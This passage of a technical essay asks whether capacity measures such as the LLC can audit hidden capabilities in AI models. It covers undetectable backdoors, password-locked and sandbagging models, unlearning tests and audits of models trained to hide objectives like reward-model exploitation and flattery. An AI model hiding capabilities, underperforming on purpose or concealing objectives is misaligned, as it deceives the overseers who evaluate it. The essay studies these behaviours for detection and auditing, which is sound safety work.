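The subtraction can go wrong even if every measurement is exact. Suppose the four-weight network also has a hidden capability D, which requires w₄ = 1, so the network now pins down four directions. An auditor who knows only about A and B measures two directions for each, adds them to get four, and finds nothing left over. The sum hides D because it counts w₂, which A and B both use, twice. Measuring A and B jointly gives three directions, which correctly leaves one unexplained.

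Joint measurement doesn't reveal a hidden capability that shares all its weights with known ones. Capability C from the previous section requires only w₂ = 1, so it leaves no remainder once A and B are accounted for. The remainder measures the capacity the hidden capability needs beyond what the model's other capabilities already use, which can be far less than the capacity it occupies. For example, a model that can translate French and summarize English probably needs little extra capacity to summarize French.

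A remainder can also appear when there is no hidden capability. The previous section described two capabilities whose separate LLCs sum to 1 and whose joint LLC is 5/4, so subtracting the separate values from the joint one leaves 1/4. The network with ten spare neurons had an LLC of 2 even though it had no capability.

In a language model, the biggest problem would be compiling the list of known capabilities. Anything the auditor leaves off the list ends up in the remainder, and most of these omissions will be harmless, such as the rules of an obscure card game or the spelling of Welsh village names. So a large remainder would be normal, and its size wouldn't show whether it contained anything dangerous.

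### The size of what is hidden

Even if an auditor solved these problems, measurement error would remain, and it would probably have to be extremely small for the measurement to reveal an untested capability. Vergara-Browne and colleagues used a 4,358-bit program to turn a weak mathematics score into a strong one. At 2 to 4 bits per parameter, the 32 billion parameters of Olmo3-32B can store 64 to 128 billion bits, which is about 15 to 29 million times the size of the program. This ratio is a rough estimate, not a result of the experiments. It combines a program length with storage figures from other, mostly much smaller networks, so only the order of magnitude matters.

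No estimate of a network's total capacity is nearly that accurate. When Morris and colleagues stored weights in 32 bits instead of 16, their capacity estimate rose by 0.32 bits per parameter. For a model with 32 billion parameters, that difference alone is about 10 billion bits, more than two million times the length of the program.

However, the 4,358 bits are only the size of the switch, and the capability behind it could be much larger. Whether that capability would show up in the remainder depends on what else uses the same computation. If it relies on arithmetic and English that the model also uses for visible tasks, the auditor subtracts them along with those tasks, leaving little more than the switch.

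A hidden store of facts should be easier to notice, because unrelated facts can share little storage, but an auditor could still miss one the size of an encyclopedia. A store of a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, would take up 0.8 to 1.6 percent of the model's storage. A store of 14 billion bits, enough for English Wikipedia by Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate, would take up 11 to 22 percent. Both shares are smaller than the uncertainty in the model's total capacity, which could be anywhere from 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

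### Measuring without the trigger

The total also depends on the data, because effective dimension, the LLC and local volume all reflect how a network's outputs or losses change on a chosen set of inputs. If none of those inputs exercises capability D, w₄ looks free, and the measured total for the four-weight network is three directions instead of four. The auditor subtracts the three directions for A and B and finds no remainder.

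A network with a trigger shows how complete this blindness can be. Suppose its output is

f(x) = g(x) + s(x) · h(x), with s(x) = max(0, t(x) − b)

Here g is the ordinary behavior, h is the hidden computation, t measures how strongly the trigger is present, and b is a threshold. On an ordinary input, t is well below b, so s is zero and stays zero if the weights change slightly. Small changes to the weights behind s or h therefore don't affect the output, and the Fisher matrix has only zeros for those weights, however many there are. Ablating h doesn't change the output on ordinary inputs either.

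In this idealized case, pruning the network to preserve its ordinary capabilities would delete h, even if nobody knew h was there. Real networks may not separate h from the ordinary capabilities so cleanly. In some of the parity networks that Michaud and colleagues pruned, part of the unwanted task survived because it shared neurons with the wanted one.

An auditor would still have to choose data even if they measured the weights directly, for example by losslessly compressing the model file. Training leaves many weights with digits that don't affect any output, and lossless compression has to preserve those digits too. At 16 bits per weight, Olmo3-32B takes up 512 billion bits, but the storage figures above suggest that it can hold at most 128 billion bits of data, so most of the file could be noise. To separate that noise from hidden knowledge, the auditor would have to see what the weights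 do with particular inputs.

Including a few triggered inputs by luck is not enough for most measures, because they use averages. As Donoway and colleagues showed, a rule that applies only to rare inputs barely improves the average loss. The same dilution affects curvature. Let π be the fraction of inputs that contain the trigger, H₀ the Hessian on ordinary inputs and H₁ the Hessian on triggered ones. The Hessian on the mixture is

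H = (1 − π)H₀ + πH₁

Suppose one input in a million contains the trigger, and a direction that matters only for the hidden behavior has an eigenvalue of 10 on those inputs. Its eigenvalue on the mixture is then 0.00001, so at a threshold of z = 0.01 it adds about a thousandth of a direction to MacKay's count. Lowering z enough to count it would also add many ordinary directions from the tail of the spectrum.

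In theory, the LLC doesn't have this problem, because multiplying a loss by a constant leaves the exponent unchanged. The hidden behavior adds the same amount to the exact LLC whether its trigger appears in half of the inputs or in one of a million. The SGLD estimator does have the problem, because its localizing term brings back a threshold. With γ = 1 and n = 50,000, that threshold is about 0.0002, and the direction in the example would contribute only about 4 percent of its full amount. A sample of 50,000 inputs would also have only a 5 percent chance of containing the trigger.

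A capability triggered by a secret password is even harder to find. If the password were ten tokens chosen at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, there would be about 10⁴⁷ possibilities, so no sample of ordinary text would contain the right one.

### Backdoored networks

Backdoored networks are a good test for these measures because researchers know what is hidden in them. An attacker typically creates a backdoor by adding a small pattern to some training images and changing their labels to a target label. The trained network then classifies normal images correctly but gives the target label to any image with the pattern.

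No one appears to have published an estimate of the LLC of a backdoored network, or a test of whether backdoors make networks harder to compress. Several studies have looked at the Hessian, with mixed results.

*Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues, 2024) compares normal and backdoored image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. The backdoored networks converged to sharper minima, where the Hessian of the loss had a larger top eigenvalue and trace. The difference became clear late in training, once the networks had learned both the normal task and the backdoor. Karim and colleagues attribute the sharper minima to having to fit two data distributions at once.

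They computed the Hessian on training samples. If these include the poisoned images, the measurement uses the trigger, which an auditor wouldn't have. Their theoretical argument gives the backdoored network a higher upper limit on steepness, which doesn't prove that the network is steeper. Even a reliable difference in the top eigenvalue or the trace would be a difference in steepness, not in the number of directions the network uses.

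Other evidence suggests that sharpness is an unreliable sign of a backdoor. *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (2025) found that poisoning barely changed the top eigenvalue of the weight Hessian in logistic regression on handwritten digits, although it had a much larger effect on curvature with respect to the input. It also cites earlier work in which attackers avoided the sharp curvature by editing the weights directly instead of poisoning the data. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defenses, found that for some triggers the loss was flatter on poisoned data than on clean data. *BackdoorBench* compared two kinds of data, whereas Karim and colleagues compared two kinds of network, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

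In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) argue, by contrast, that a backdoor must lie mostly in directions that are flat on clean data, since otherwise it would interfere with normal performance. This is compatible with the sharper minima that Karim and colleagues found, because a direction in the mixture formula above can be flat in H₀ and steep in H₁.

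Their method uses the sampler behind LLC estimates, but for a different purpose. They let the weights wander around the trained values and record how the loss changes on a new input and on a set of trusted inputs. If the network processes the new input in the usual way, its loss should rise and fall together with the losses on the trusted inputs. For small movements, the covariance between the losses on two inputs is approximately

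∇ℓ₁ᵀ (βH + γI)⁻¹ ∇ℓ₂

where ∇ℓ₁ and ∇ℓ₂ are the gradients of the two losses and H is the Hessian on the trusted inputs. If one gradient lies entirely in steep directions of H and the other entirely in flat ones, the covariance is zero. Keenan and colleagues flag inputs whose losses correlate only weakly with the trusted ones.

The method did better overall than earlier defenses on image classifiers, though all methods did much worse when the attacker had poisoned very little of the data. It also worked well on language models, including one that researchers had trained to hide its backdoor from detectors that use activations. This is good evidence that the local geometry contains information about hidden mechanisms. But the method flags suspicious inputs as they arrive, so it can't detect anything until somebody uses the trigger, and it doesn't measure how much a network contains.

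The remainder argument would be straightforward to test directly on small networks. Researchers could train many clean and backdoored networks in the same way, estimate the LLC of each on clean data only, and check whether the two groups differ by more than networks with different random seeds normally do. If they don't, the method has little chance of working on a single language model, which has no clean counterpart for comparison.

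### Testing a suspected capability

An evaluator who suspects a particular capability can try to bring it out and measure how much information that takes, for example as excess description length. The evaluator supplies inputs that use the capability, and doesn't need an accurate capacity total or a complete list of the model's other capabilities. If little information is needed, that suggests the model already contained most of what the task requires.

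To test elicitation methods, researchers need models with known hidden capabilities. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) created such models by training language models to perform at full ability when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the full performance without the password.

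Fine-tuning on a single good worked answer often recovered most of the hidden performance in writing code and solving mathematics problems, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. The difference may be smaller when measured in bits. The answer to a four-option question carries at most 2 bits on average, so 300 answers carry at most 600 bits. A 200-token worked solution at 3 bits per token also carries 600 bits, although much of that is wording. Greenblatt and colleagues likewise suggest that whole responses are more informative than single letters.

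Without good demonstrations, they could still recover much of the performance by rewarding correct answers, but only if the locked model sometimes answered correctly. Small models locked from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked by later fine-tuning. Both kinds had learned the same task, so the difference reflects how firmly they were locked, not the size of the capability.

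Greenblatt and colleagues warn that capabilities hidden for other reasons may be harder to elicit. When given the password, their locked models imitated other models specially trained for the task, which may have made the capability unusually easy to elicit. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, argue that success on easily unlocked models is weak evidence about more capable models, and built test models that resist elicitation better.

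In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared a mix of normal models and models that deliberately underperformed, and another team tried to tell them apart but couldn't do so reliably. Training on a single correct demonstration restored the full performance of every underperforming model, but it sometimes improved the normal models too, which led to false alarms.

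These false alarms matter less for finding hidden capabilities than for finding deliberate deception. If one demonstration greatly improves a normal model, that model also had a capability it wasn't showing, perhaps because it had misunderstood the format. The effort needed to elicit a capability can indicate that the model already had it, but not why the model didn't show it.

A low bit count is also hard to interpret without a control. If the tested model needs to absorb only 500 bits to reach the required score, and a similar model trained without the relevant data needs 500,000, the tested model almost certainly had most of the capability already. If both need only 500 bits, the task may just be easy to learn. A high bit count is weaker evidence that the model lacked the capability, because the evaluator may have used a poor method, and the measured count is only an upper limit on the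 bits needed.

Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, give a more precise idea of how small a lock can be. They changed the strength of one direction in the activations at a single layer, without altering any weights. This recovered the hidden ability to answer science questions in 28 of 33 runs on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, with a median recovery of 96 percent. In a model with activations 4,096 numbers wide, such as Llama-3-8B, the edit consists of 4,096 numbers for the direction and one for its new strength. At 16 bits each, that is about 66,000 bits, or 8 kilobytes.

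The same edit failed at every layer when the researchers had installed the lock by retraining a whole band of layers. Inserting the activations that the password would have produced did work. The base models and questions were the same in both cases, so what it took to unlock the capability depended on the lock, not on the capability itself.

Tan and colleagues found the direction by comparing each model's activations in its locked and honest conditions, which an outside auditor usually can't do. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) replaces the honest condition with one in which the evaluator supplies the opening words of the model's response. This partly brings out the hidden capability, giving the evaluator something to compare with the locked condition.

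All of these methods start with a researcher's suspicion about a particular task. Taylor and colleagues found that demonstrations of tasks on which the models weren't underperforming didn't restore performance on the tasks where they were. Greenblatt and colleagues had more success restoring performance across subjects, and even across passwords, but training on a subject outside the locked set was not very effective. Elicitation can therefore reveal a capability that a model has never shown, but usually only if someone looks for it.

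### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Some backdoors are undetectable by any practical measurement. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved two such results under different assumptions about the auditor.

One way to hide a capability works against auditors who can only run the model. The attacker adds a component that checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature and changes the output if it does. If secure signature schemes exist, nobody without the secret key can efficiently find an input on which the altered model differs from the original. This doesn't rule out detection by measuring capacity, since an auditor with access to the weights might notice the extra component.

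The other result applies even if the auditor has all the weights and the training data. It concerns networks with a single hidden layer, in which the trainer draws the incoming weights at random, leaves them fixed, and trains only the output weights. A dishonest trainer draws the incoming weights from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret direction. Moving an input a little in that direction changes the network's answer. Assuming that continuous learning with errors, a problem from lattice-based cryptography, has no efficient solution, no efficient algorithm can tell the dishonest network from an honest one.

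The theorem covers every measure that an auditor could compute in a reasonable time, however much the estimators improve. If a Hessian spectrum, an LLC estimate or a compressed file size reliably differed between the two networks, computing it would be an efficient way to tell them apart, which would contradict the theorem.

Ordinarily trained networks don't necessarily meet the theorem's conditions. The trainer must use a secret key to choose the random weights and then leave the hidden layer unchanged, whereas training a language model normally changes the weights in every layer. A capability that a model picked up by accident involves no such key, and neither do the password locks that researchers install by fine-tuning. The backdoor in the proof also only changes a classifier's answer, so the proof doesn't show that a large body of knowledge could be hidden equally well. The theorem rules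 out a measure that detects every possible backdoor, but it doesn't establish how many hidden capabilities a measure could find in real models.

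## Could these measures audit what a model has learned?

An auditor would need a different measure for each of these questions: when training added something, whether unlearning really removed a capability, whether publishing a model's weights makes a harmful task easier, and whether a good score comes from memory or from a rule.

### When did training add something?

Researchers can estimate the LLC at every saved checkpoint and look for changes in the curve, without deciding in advance what the model might be learning. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tried this on two small transformers. One was a language model with about 3 million parameters and two layers of attention heads. The other had about 50,000 parameters and learned to do linear regression from examples in its input. They smoothed each LLC curve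 and put a boundary wherever it briefly levelled off, which divided the training of each model into five stages. For the language model, they found these changes:

| Training steps | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | to predict the next token from the current one |
| 900 to 6,500 | common sequences of three or four tokens, and the use of position |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | heads that attend to the previous token began to form |
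| 8,500 to 17,000 | induction heads formed, and the model began to learn from its context |
| after 17,000 | no significant change found |

The LLC fell in the third stage of the language model's training. It also fell late in the regression model's training, while that model was still improving on typical inputs. This is good evidence that the estimate wasn't just mirroring the loss, because it would then have kept rising as the regression model improved. In one of Ji and colleagues' experiments on Pythia-1B, the estimate did mirror the loss.

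The match between stages and changes is weaker evidence, because Hoogland and colleagues found the boundaries first and then looked for changes to explain them. With enough metrics, some would probably change near any boundary. A fairer test would fix the metrics in advance and check whether they change more at the LLC boundaries than at randomly chosen steps. The boundaries also don't show when a capability starts to form. The heads that later formed the induction circuit began to work together in the second stage, before their attention patterns or the model's outputs measurably changed.

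Other training runs gave similar stages. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) used the same stages, but the language model's last stage was still unexplained. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that researchers have matched LLC changes to known events only after training, and have not yet predicted a transition.

No one appears to have published a similar division into stages for a model with billions of parameters. Urdshals and colleagues estimated the LLC of Pythia checkpoints with up to 6.9 billion parameters, but used the results to study compression. The compute required is one obstacle. Estimating the LLC across all checkpoints of the 3-million-parameter model took about 200 GPU hours, although Hoogland and colleagues later used fewer sampling runs and needed only about 2 TPU hours per model.

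Simpler methods can find transitions in larger models. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) tracks grammar scores and the similarity of activations between checkpoints in three models with about a billion parameters. In Pythia-1B, accuracy on a grammar test rose from about 50 percent, which is chance, to over 90 percent between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens. If the auditor has a test for the capability, a curve like this takes less compute to produce than an LLC curve and is easier to interpret. The LLC would be more useful for choosing which checkpoints to examine when no test exists yet.

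### Was a capability removed or only suppressed?

Developers sometimes try to remove a dangerous capability from a trained model, which is called unlearning. A low score on a test of that capability afterwards doesn't show whether it is gone or only hidden. In a relearning test, the auditor fine-tunes the model on relevant material and records how much fine-tuning it takes to restore the capability, then does the same with a model that never had the capability. If the first model needs far less, much of the capability was still in its weights.

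Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, ran this test on models with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. They tried to remove biology in several ways, then fine-tuned each model until its loss on biology matched that of a model trained on everything:

| How they removed biology | Biology tokens needed to restore it | Relative to the strict filter |
|---|---|---|
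| Unlearning after training, with a method called RMU | 13 million | 0.14 |
| Leaving out biology articles (weak filter) | 85 million | 0.92 |
| Also leaving out medicine, chemistry and earth science (strict filter) | 92 million | 1 |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million | 1 |

RMU pushes the model's activations on biology text in a random direction, but evidently left most of the knowledge recoverable. Selective gradient masking reserves a few neurons and attention heads for biology during training and sets them to zero afterwards. By this test, it worked as well as never showing the model any biology articles. RMU's ratio is 0.14 with the strict filter and 0.15 with the weak one, so the choice of control hardly matters here.

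Shilov and colleagues also express leftover knowledge as an equivalent amount of training data. In a smaller experiment with English and Spanish stories, they left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled, so the method could not force what the model learned from them into the reserved parts. After they zeroed those parts, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens. This unit is easy to understand, but it depends on the model's outputs, so it could miss suppressed knowledge.

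Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed that a model can retain traces of a capability that don't appear in its outputs. They trained one model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and an otherwise identical model on English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model on text in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically, with a KL divergence close to zero. The formerly bilingual model still relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it. A student that started from random weights and imitated the same English-only model learned Korean about as slowly as that model did. The results were similar in an arithmetic experiment that kept addition and subtraction but removed multiplication and division.

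These models would also be a good test of the LLC and the Fisher spectrum. If either measure, computed on Korean text, differed between the formerly bilingual model and the student, it would provide information about suppressed knowledge that the models' outputs do not.

Because a fresh student doesn't inherit what its teacher has hidden, Lee and colleagues propose distillation as a way to make unlearning last. A cheaper version mixes the unlearned model's weights with noise and then repairs the damaged network by distillation. They measure its robustness as

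(P − P_unlearned) / (P_filtered − P_unlearned)

where each P is the performance on the removed capability after relearning. Suppose relearning brings the unlearned model to 80 percent accuracy, the filtered control to 20 percent and the repaired model to 35 percent. The robustness is then (35 − 80)/(20 − 80) = 0.75. More noise gave greater robustness but required more repair. The strongest setting matched the filtered control with 60 to 80 percent of the computing power needed to train it.

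Fine-tuning on unrelated text can give even clearer evidence of suppression. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) compares models trained without texts related to biological threats with models trained on such texts and then modified to suppress what they had learned. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid the suppression, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. The same fine-tuning had no effect on the models trained without the texts, which also resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text.

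Slow relearning doesn't always mean that the knowledge is gone. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) tests 11 modified copies of Llama-3.1-8B. Two copies, one unlearned with RMU and the other with a variant of it, regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy after modest fine-tuning. Some others regained little because unlearning had badly damaged their general behavior. In *UNO* (2025), unlearned image generators relearned handwritten digits more slowly than a model that had never seen them, but relearned a facial attribute faster. Lost knowledge alone can't explain why they were slower than a model that had never seen the digits, so the unlearning had probably made the network harder to train. The auditor should therefore check that the unlearned model and the comparison model can still learn something unrelated at about the same rate.

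Some relearning tests lack a control without the capability. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) fine-tunes each unlearned model on 40 of 400 forgotten examples for 64 steps and measures how far it returns toward the original model. This can rank unlearning methods, but it doesn't show how close any of them comes to removing the capability.

The results of these experiments are in tokens, steps or accuracy, which are hard to compare between tasks. Excess description length would give the result in bits. Measuring it takes little extra work if each example is new, because fine-tuning already computes the loss on each batch before updating the weights.

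### Does releasing the weights make a harmful task easier?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can modify them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that users can fine-tune such a model for harmful purposes or undo its safety training. Testing the model only in its published form can therefore badly underestimate what people could do with it.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose measuring the risk by how much information the model contains about the harmful task, C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ). Without a good estimate of C(T_δ), the proposal defines the quantity we want to know but does not provide a way to measure it.

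Even an exact value for the information a model contains about a task could be misleading. Suppose the shortest program for a task is a billion bits long without a model, 5 million with a pretrained model and 10,000 with a post-trained one. Post-training has made the program 500 times shorter, but the information in the model about the task has risen by only about half a percent. The conditional complexity C(T_δ | θ), which is the program's length given the model, is more useful here, and one can at least find upper bounds for it.

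A release decision also depends on which models are already public. The relevant saving is closer to

C(T_δ | θ_old) − C(T_δ | θ_old, θ_new)

where θ_old stands for the weights already available. A new model could contain a billion bits about a task and still save nobody any effort, because an older model contains the same information. This version avoids the unknown C(T_δ), although subtracting two upper limits still doesn't give a reliable bound on the saving.

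A short program can also be hard to find. The ten-token password from the previous section takes only about 156 bits to write down, but nobody could guess it, while a public dataset of a billion bits takes seconds to download. A bit count doesn't measure the expertise, computing power and access to data that an attacker needs.

Current tests instead modify a model and measure its scores afterward. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology they used reinforcement learning with web browsing, and for cybersecurity they trained the model on hacking challenges. The modified models did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the company's "High" risk level in both areas. gpt-oss might have slightly increased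 biological capabilities beyond those of other open models.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) likewise compares the model with a fixed risk level and with other open models. The second comparison is a rough substitute for the saving above. Both comparisons depend on how well the testers elicited the capability. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) states that ordinary tests of inputs and outputs give only a lower limit on the worst case, and calls for adversarial fine-tuning before any open-weight release. But a score after fine-tuning is still a lower limit, because someone else may have a better method.

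The length of a program that reproduces a successful fine-tuning run is an upper limit on the number of bits needed to reach that run's score. If testers published scores at several program lengths, readers could see whether the capability is available after a small change or only after extensive training.

### Did the model memorize or find a rule?

The most direct test is to give the model new problems. If it has memorized answers to a set of word problems, changing the numbers should lower its score. A complexity measure is useful mainly when the auditor can't make new problems or can't be sure the model hasn't seen them.

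Complexity measures work best for comparing networks with the same design and training data. The LLC estimates for modular addition, for example, separated networks that had learned the rule from networks that had memorized random tables. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) uses a compression-based measure to track the change from memorization to generalization. But *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) reports only mixed evidence that changes in free energy, which includes the LLC, predict how long a transition takes. It leaves a direct comparison of memorizing and generalizing image classifiers to future work.

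A single high value is hard to interpret. Suppose a rule takes 1,000 bits to store and a list of answers takes 2,000. A network that holds both may need about 3,000 bits, so it looks even more like a memorizer than a network that holds only the list, although it can solve new problems. The difference is even harder to see in a language model because of everything else the model has learned.

A low value can be more conclusive. If the answers would take 20,000 bits to store without using any pattern, a 5,000-bit program that gets them all right must exploit a pattern. The 13-parameter update that raised Qwen2.5's mathematics score has 208 bits, enough for only about 20 random three-digit answers, so it can't have worked by storing the answers to a large test. It could still have brought out answers already stored in the original weights. To rule this out, the auditor would have to start from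 a model trained before anyone wrote the problems.

### What do auditors use today?

Most published audits look for hidden behaviors rather than capabilities. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. Other teams then tried to find the hidden objective. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), several teams succeeded, relying heavily on samples of the training data, while the team without access to the data failed.

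Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built a larger test with 56 models. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and had been trained not to admit it. An AI agent investigated each model with ordinary chat and usually one additional tool, then made ten guesses about the behavior. It succeeded if any guess was right:

| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
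|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Another model writes texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Another model sets up conversations in which the target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Another model writes openings for the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

None of the 13 tool configurations measures an LLC, a description length or any other form of capacity. The tools that use the model's internals read or change its activations. Success averaged 46.9 percent across five of these tools, up from 40.2 percent, on one group of models that were relatively easy to audit, but the tools did little or no good on harder ones. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that some tools produced accurate evidence that the agent failed to use. A bit count would probably help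 such an agent even less, since it gives no hint of what the behavior is.

Capacity measures are also poorly suited to detecting these behaviors. A language model can already flatter people, so making it do so more often may take very few bits. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) takes a more direct approach by training models to report the behaviors they have learned. On AuditBench, an agent with this tool did substantially better than agents with any earlier tool. It is unclear how far such results apply to behaviors that researchers did not deliberately install. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) raises this doubt about tests that use narrow fine-tuning to install the behavior.

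*Pando* (2026) offers a better setting for testing capacity measures. Its models learn known decision rules over ten named fields, and an auditor must predict their decisions on new inputs after seeing ten examples. A full three-level decision tree takes about 31 bits to describe, not counting the values at which it branches. Researchers could train models on trees of different depths and check whether the LLC or the excess description length rises with the length of the rule. They could then repeat the test with random decisions, which the models would have to memorize.

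### What could an auditor report now?

An auditor can already report an upper limit on how much information must be added to a particular model for it to reach a required score on a specific task, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues did for grade-school mathematics. The report should include the unmodified model's score and list what the bit count leaves out, such as Python's libraries.

It should also state the methods, training data and computing power used in the search. For a relearning test, it should give the result for a control that never had the capability. It should also state whether the model could consult documents. In *Deep Ignorance*, the filtered models answered questions about biological threats poorly from memory but well when the prompt contained a passage with the answer.

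The result of an audit also depends on the test questions. On the original version of the multiple-choice test that *Deep Ignorance* uses, always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. An update could therefore raise the score by teaching a model to pick the longest answer, and the auditor might report a very small number of bits for a capability that the model doesn't have.

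If no method reaches the required score, the auditor can report only that the search failed within its budget. For example, 305 million tokens failed to restore the filtered models' knowledge, but a shorter, better-chosen text might still do so. By contrast, anyone can verify a successful program by running it again and checking the score.
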